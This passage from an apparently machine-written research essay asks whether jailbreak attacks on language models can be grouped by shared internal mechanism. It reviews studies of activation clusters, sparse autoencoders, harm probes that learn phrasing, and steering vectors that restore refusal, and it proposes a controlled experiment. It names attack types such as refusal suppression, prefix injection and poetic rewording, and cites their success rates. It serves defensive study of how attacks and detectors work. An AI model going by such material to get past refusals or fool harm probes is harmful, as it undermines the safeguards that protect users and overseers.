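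It is also hard to decide when two causes are the same. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2009 that the answer depends partly on people's purposes, since a mechanism can be described in more or less detail. All jailbreaks share a mechanism if it is described as "the model answered when it should have refused", but almost every prompt has its own if the mechanism is the exact set of features that changed. A practical rule is to choose the level of detail at which the groups predict something useful, such as which attacks a given fix will stop, and to state that level when naming the groups.

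### Agreement between independent kinds of evidence

The congruence test rests on the requirement that several independent kinds of evidence support the same groups, which still holds under Boyd's account and despite the analogy's failures. For jailbreaks, the evidence could include activations at a fixed layer and position, which patches restore refusal, which models each attack defeats, and which attacks stop working after training against a single member of the group. These methods can all go wrong, but they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, so groups that appear in all of them would be hard to dismiss as a product of one method.

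Agreement between kinds of evidence is weaker support when they share a source of error. In *The philosophy of total evidence and its relevance for phylogenetic inference*, Rieppel argues that congruence tests only whether statements about traits cohere, and coherent statements can still be mistaken. Rieppel therefore wants each statement of homology to have at least an approximate, revisable grounding in causes before biologists add it to the analysis.

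Two groupings of jailbreaks could agree even if the attacks in each group don't share a mechanism. If an automated judge often wrongly marks replies to encoded requests as safe, success rates and probes trained on those rates will both make encoding attacks look different, even if the model complied for the same reason it does with other attacks. Clusters of activations may also reproduce clusters of text, because a model has to represent a prompt's words and format to process it, even if these have nothing to do with why the attack succeeded. A high adjusted Rand index between the two clusterings would then only show that both reflect wording. To test for a shared mechanism, researchers need to compare attacks while holding the wording constant, or change the wording while the effect on the model stays the same.

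## Separating mechanism from wording inside the model

Activations also encode a prompt's words and format, so when researchers group attacks by their activations, they may still be grouping them by form. The rival views disagree mostly about whether researchers can separate form from mechanism.

### Clusters that may follow the template

Ball and colleagues met this problem in the 2024 preprint of their study. They plotted the activation changes behind their jailbreak vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most. Prompts with the same jailbreak type formed clear clusters. In the two Vicuna models, related types were also close together. For example, refusal suppression was near an attack that restricts writing style, and two attacks that hide the request among unrelated writing tasks were near each other. This grouping of related types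 was less distinct in Qwen and MPT.

The researchers noted that a person sorting the jailbreaks by meaning would produce much the same clusters. They warned that the clusters don't necessarily show shared processes, because attacks with different meanings could still trigger similar pathways. This warning is justified because most types put the same text around every question, so their prompts would probably cluster even if that text had no effect on refusal. GCG prompts also clustered, even though their strings were different for every question and had no readable meaning. Shared words can't explain that, but shared form might, since the same search program produced all the strings and they were all near-gibberish.

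Sparse autoencoders can pick up templates as well. For *LLMSymGuard* (later renamed ConceptGuard), Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained an SAE on the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, using harmful prompts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten as indirect questions. Of its 8,192 features, 473 were active enough to study. The researchers classed 339 of these (72%) as "junk", meaning they responded mainly to punctuation, common words or boilerplate. One junk feature responded most strongly to a single word in the opening phrase, which the researchers had made the same in every prompt.

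The other 134 features, which they called "rich", responded to meaningful content but were not specific to harm. A rule that blocked any prompt with at least one strongly active rich feature caught 92.8% of the harmful test prompts and 91.2% of the harmless ones. Deeper layers of a larger model might have a smaller share of junk, since early layers mostly represent simple properties of the text. Aswal and Hudelot kept only prompts that had succeeded, so they could not check whether even the rich features were related to success. A taxonomist who described attacks by their most active features could easily sort them by boilerplate. Kumar and Ahuja's method is less prone to this because it chooses features by their estimated effect on refusal.

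In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared jailbreaks with benign prompts in eight models. They arranged each layer's activations in a three-way table of prompts, word positions and activation values, and broke the table down into 20 patterns. A simple classifier then used the strength of these patterns in each prompt to predict whether the prompt was a jailbreak. The classifier was reliable in every model, even in early layers.

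The format of the prompts explains this separation better than a failure of safety does. Three of the models were base models, which had never learned to refuse, and a fourth was a version of Llama from which other developers had removed refusal. A jailbreak has little or no refusal to overcome in these models, yet the prompts still separated. The jailbreaks were mostly persona attacks, role-play and open instructions to ignore the rules, which a classifier could recognise by style. Kadali and Papalexakis did not compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and they caution that a layer where the prompts separate well does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

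They also tried skipping any layer of the Llama model without refusal where the classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 0.7. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still received normal answers. However, incoherent or truncated text counted as a successful defence. The method skipped layers only when a prompt resembled a jailbreak, so it would damage answers to jailbreaks more than other answers even if the skipped layers had no connection with safety. Skipping the same layers on harmless role-play prompts would have tested this.

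### Probes that learn phrasing

The best evidence that this kind of mistake happens in practice comes from probes for harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of several Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, the probes detected at most 43%, and in some cases fewer than 1%.

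To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers compared them with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. This classifier was between 84% and 100% accurate on familiar datasets, and usually above 95%, so a probe could score highly there without detecting harm. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless, keeping the sentence structure and length, and then rephrase the harmless versions. The table shows the probes' accuracy on requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. The right answer is "harmful" in the first column of figures and "harmless" in the other two.

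| Model | Original requests | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes wrongly flagged between 74% and 79% of the harmless requests that kept the original phrasing, but far fewer after GPT-4o reworded them. Individual words also mattered, as the probes wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless questions in the XSTest test set, which contain alarming words (such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program). Probes on the first and middle layers failed on unfamiliar data in much the same way as probes on the last layer, and so did probes on base models.

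Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their controls support this, but they tested harmful content only in its original phrasing, while they tested harmless content in both phrasings. If the probes still recognised harmful requests in new phrasing, they would have to be detecting some harm as well. The result also doesn't show that activations lack information about harm. When the researchers asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. Harm and phrasing nearly always went together in the training data, so a probe could fit the data using either one.

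Better training data should therefore help, and later work suggests it does to some extent. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself, where harmful and harmless questions share alarming words. The study measured them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On kinds of question left out of training, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On a separate set of prompts, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes therefore detected more than wording, but their scores still depended partly on whether a prompt seemed harmful.

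An easy way to check whether a probe detects harmfulness is to measure how well it separates two collections of harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran this check on an early-layer probe, which scored 0.866 at telling the harmless collections apart but only 0.643 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it was mostly detecting topic. A classifier of attack families should be tested the same way, using harmless prompts written in the style of each family. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports probes that transfer better when a classification instruction follows each prompt, but it does not claim that they detect true harmfulness, because the instruction is itself a pattern that a probe could learn.

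### Comparing successes and failures

These results concern harmful content, but a taxonomy of mechanisms needs to explain why attacks succeed. The most useful control is to compare attempts that use the same template but have different outcomes, because the template can't explain any difference between them.

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, show how much this control can change a result. They gave Qwen3 14B about 1,200 harmful requests in prose and as poems. The poems drew harmful answers 46.9% of the time and the prose 10.4%. Using a summary of where the model directed its attention while answering, a classifier could tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Within either format, it predicted whether the answer would be harmful with only about 66% accuracy.

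If the study had pooled the formats, a classifier that recognised only poetry would have identified 82% of the successful attacks and 63% of the failed ones, because 563 of the 688 harmful answers were replies to poems and 1,072 of the 1,709 safe answers were replies to prose. That result could look like evidence about how jailbreaks work, but it wouldn't explain why one poem succeeds and another fails. The weak result within each format doesn't rule out a stronger one, since the study looked only at attention and averaged over many details.

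Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found a clearer signal of success. They put 100 harmful requests into wrappers from five families, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmful answers from 5 to 27. They then scored each prompt with a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests from the model's attention. Attention is usually measured at a position that moves when the prompt gets longer, so they inserted a few artificial tokens near the start of the input and always measured there.

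The classifier generally gave successful attacks lower harmfulness scores than failed ones. A successful attack scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers removed the average differences between wrapper families, the figure rose to 33%. The choice of wrapper therefore explains some of the difference, but what remains is good evidence that a weaker harmfulness signal is associated with success even among attacks with similar form. However, three of the families had only two successes each, so most of the evidence comes from the other two.

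The researchers also trained a classifier to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. It scored 0.930 on the same 0-to-1 scale for familiar wrappers and 0.875 when they left the tested family out of training. It transferred much better than Kirch and colleagues' classifiers did to held-out attacks, perhaps because all five families were text wrappers and because the score reflects ranking and doesn't depend on a cut-off. On a broader collection of jailbreaks, the classifier scored 0.725, while one using only word counts scored 0.651, so wording could predict much of the success in that collection, but not all of it.

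Two attempts that share a template may contain different requests, and models guard against some requests more strongly than others. The plain requests that Llama answered in Luo and colleagues' tests tended to have lower harmfulness scores, although there were only five of them. Researchers should therefore compare the same request in two versions of a template, one that works and one that doesn't.

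Three of the attacks Ball and colleagues studied are suitable for separating mechanism from wording, because each has a weakened counterpart that keeps much of the template's wording but removes the part that should make it work. The table gives attack success rates from their 2024 preprint.

| Attack | Change in the weakened version | Vicuna 13B: original | Vicuna 13B: weakened | Qwen1.5 14B: original | Qwen1.5 14B: weakened |
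|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Permits apologies and refusals | 84% | 5% | 47% | 1% |
| Prefix injection | Dictates a neutral greeting | 66% | 8% | 66% | 10% |
| Distractors | Tells the model to ignore the unrelated task | 79% | 7% | 65% | 25% |

Subtracting activations for the weakened version, instead of the plain request, would give a jailbreak vector without most of what is due to length, layout and vocabulary:

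v = average of a(T(P)) − average of a(T′(P))

T is the working template, T′ is the weakened one, and both averages cover the same requests. If the vectors for refusal suppression and prefix injection were still similar after this subtraction, shared layout would be a much less likely explanation for the similarity. The working and weakened templates match most closely for refusal suppression, while the two versions of the distractor attack differ in structure as well as in one instruction.

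A comparison without a shared template is much harder to interpret. Wagle and colleagues report that a dense block of features in layer 10 of Llama 2 was active during a successful attack but almost absent during a failed attack and a harmless prompt. But the two attacks were also framed differently, so the extra activity could be a response to the subject of the successful one.

### Paraphrases, translations and matched pairs

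The opposite control is to change the wording and keep the tactic. If a paraphrased attack still works and the same intervention still stops it, its group does not depend on particular words. But paraphrasing can change more than the researcher intends. When Sorokoletova and colleagues added rhyme to 30 prose requests that the model had refused, 7 became more likely to succeed. They attribute this to the synonyms that replaced alarming words to make the lines rhyme, not to the rhyme itself. A paraphrase used as a control should therefore keep any alarming words, or the researcher should change those words separately.

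Translating an attack replaces nearly all its words, but it works as a control only in languages where the model's safety training still holds. Otherwise, the translation is itself a jailbreak. In the 2024 preprint, harmful questions in Italian with no other disguise succeeded 0.9% of the time on Qwen but 23% on MPT. Translating a role-play attack into Italian would therefore be a reasonable test on Qwen, but on MPT the translation would probably act as a second attack.

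In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a prompt asks for from how it presents the request, using a model's activations. They built 6,269 prompts in which many goals appeared with several framings and many framings with several goals. They then trained a small network to split the activations into two parts, one for the goal and one for the framing.

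For Llama 3 8B, the goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal part, and the framing explained another 18%. In the framing part, the framing explained 22% and the goal 18%, so the two were only partly separated. The researchers deliberately allowed some overlap because not every goal fits every framing. Subtracting an estimate of form to build a taxonomy would probably leave some form behind and remove some of the content, so it is safer to vary the prompts themselves.

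Researchers who can't write new prompts can match existing ones by wording. They measure the text similarity of every pair of attacks, then compare pairs from the same group only with pairs from different groups whose text is equally similar. If a group reflects only wording, its advantage should disappear in this comparison. The method requires pairs of attacks that read alike but fall into different groups, and there may not be many.

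### Testing by intervention

Even with good matching, a difference in activations may be a side effect of the attack. Intervening on the model can show whether the difference matters, but this test also depends on the choice of comparison. In the 2024 preprint, Ball and colleagues steered with the vector from questions translated into Italian. The later version of the study compares that vector with the others only for similarity. The translation was a weak attack, so its vector should contain little about why jailbreaks succeed. The table shows the average share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after the researchers subtracted each kind of vector.

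| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Italian vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 36% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 15% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 4% | 61% |

On Qwen, the Italian vector stopped nearly as many attacks as the real jailbreak vectors. A vector therefore doesn't need to come from an effective attack to have most of the advantage over a random vector on that model. The Italian vector may capture a general difference between plain questions and unusual ones, or it may push the model towards refusal for some other reason. On Vicuna 13B, the jailbreak vectors were clearly better, so they probably contain something more specific. A fair test of shared mechanism should include both random vectors and vectors from failed attacks as baselines.

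### An experiment to decide the matter

Researchers could combine these controls in one experiment using existing datasets. Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 requests, and Ball and colleagues combined their attacks, including the weakened versions, with 352 requests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) adds a set of 850 different requests that all use the same attack construction, each with and without its machine-optimised ending. The requests vary because the released prompts for that attack all contained the same request, so a detector could have learned the topic instead of the attack.

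The experiment would have five steps:

1. Choose one model and at least a dozen attacks that often succeed on it. Divide the requests into two halves.
2. With the first half, group the attacks by the similarity of their text. Then group them again by an internal measurement, such as the features that Kumar and Ahuja's method has to change.
3. With the same half, derive an intervention from each attack by comparing its successes with failures that have the same or nearly the same template.
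4. With the second half, apply each intervention to the successful prompts of every other attack, and record how often refusal returns.
5. Compare the average for attacks in the same group with the average for attacks in different groups.

Forming the groups on one half of the prompts and testing on the other prevents them from fitting quirks of the test prompts. Grouping by one kind of evidence and testing by another follows the logic of the congruence test from biology.

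This example uses invented figures to show how the calculation might go for the text groups. Suppose an intervention from one attack restores refusal for 80% of prompts from another attack in the same text group, but for only 30% of prompts from attacks in other groups. The gap of 50 percentage points seems to show that the text groups match mechanisms. Now suppose the researchers divide the pairs of attacks by how similar their texts are.

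| Text similarity | Same group | Different groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 92% (80 pairs) | 87% (5 pairs) | 5 points |
| Low | 32% (20 pairs) | 27% (95 pairs) | 5 points |
| All pairs | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

Among pairs with equally similar wording, belonging to the same group makes a difference of only 5 points. Nearly all of the original gap arose because most pairs in the same group had similar wording and most pairs in different groups did not. Only five pairs had similar wording but belonged to different groups, and an estimate from so few would be unreliable.

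Wording could still matter to the mechanism even after a collapse like this. Similar words may cause the same internal failure, in which case matching would remove a genuine effect. The researchers could find out by paraphrasing the attacks and repeating the test. If an intervention derived from the original attack still worked on the paraphrase, the particular words would not be essential. They should also run the matched comparison on the internal groups, because those are supposed to capture something beyond wording.

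The competing views predict different results:

| View | Gap between text groups, before matching | Gap between internal groups, after matching on text |
|---|---|---|
| Wording largely determines how an attack works | Large | Close to zero |
| Attacks share one internal failure | Small, with high rates everywhere | Small, with high rates everywhere |
| Attacks exploit several separate failures | Depends on how closely wording follows the failures | Large |
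| Several causes lead to one decision | Larger for interventions in early layers | Large in early layers, small near the decision |

Supporters of grouping attacks by presumed weakness could run the same test on their own groups. If competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are separate causes, an intervention designed for one attack should affect other attacks assigned to the same weakness more than it affects attacks that are equally similar in wording but assigned to the other weakness.

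The number of attacks would limit the precision of the results. Twelve attacks in four equal groups form only 12 pairs within groups and 54 between them, and the pairs are not independent because each attack appears in 11 of them. The researchers could estimate how large a gap chance would produce by shuffling the attacks among groups of the same sizes many times and recalculating the gap each time.

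The experiment is most likely to fail because of a ceiling effect, in which the interventions are so strong that they stop almost every attack. This happened in the 2024 preprint, where Ball and colleagues named three pairs of attacks that were neighbours on the maps of Vicuna 13B's activations. When they steered the model with a vector from the other attack in the same pair, it stopped 119 of 120 successful prompts. Vectors from a different pair stopped 470 of 480. The gap is about one percentage point. Because vectors from different pairs already stopped 98% of the prompts, the gap could not have been more than about two points, even if the three pairs worked by different mechanisms.

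An intervention that is too weak would also hide the answer, so the researchers should choose a strength at which refusal returns in about half of all cases, as in the weaker version of the transfer test. They should then check that the model still answers harmless requests. If the gap stayed small at that strength in both early and late layers, a single shared failure would be the best explanation.
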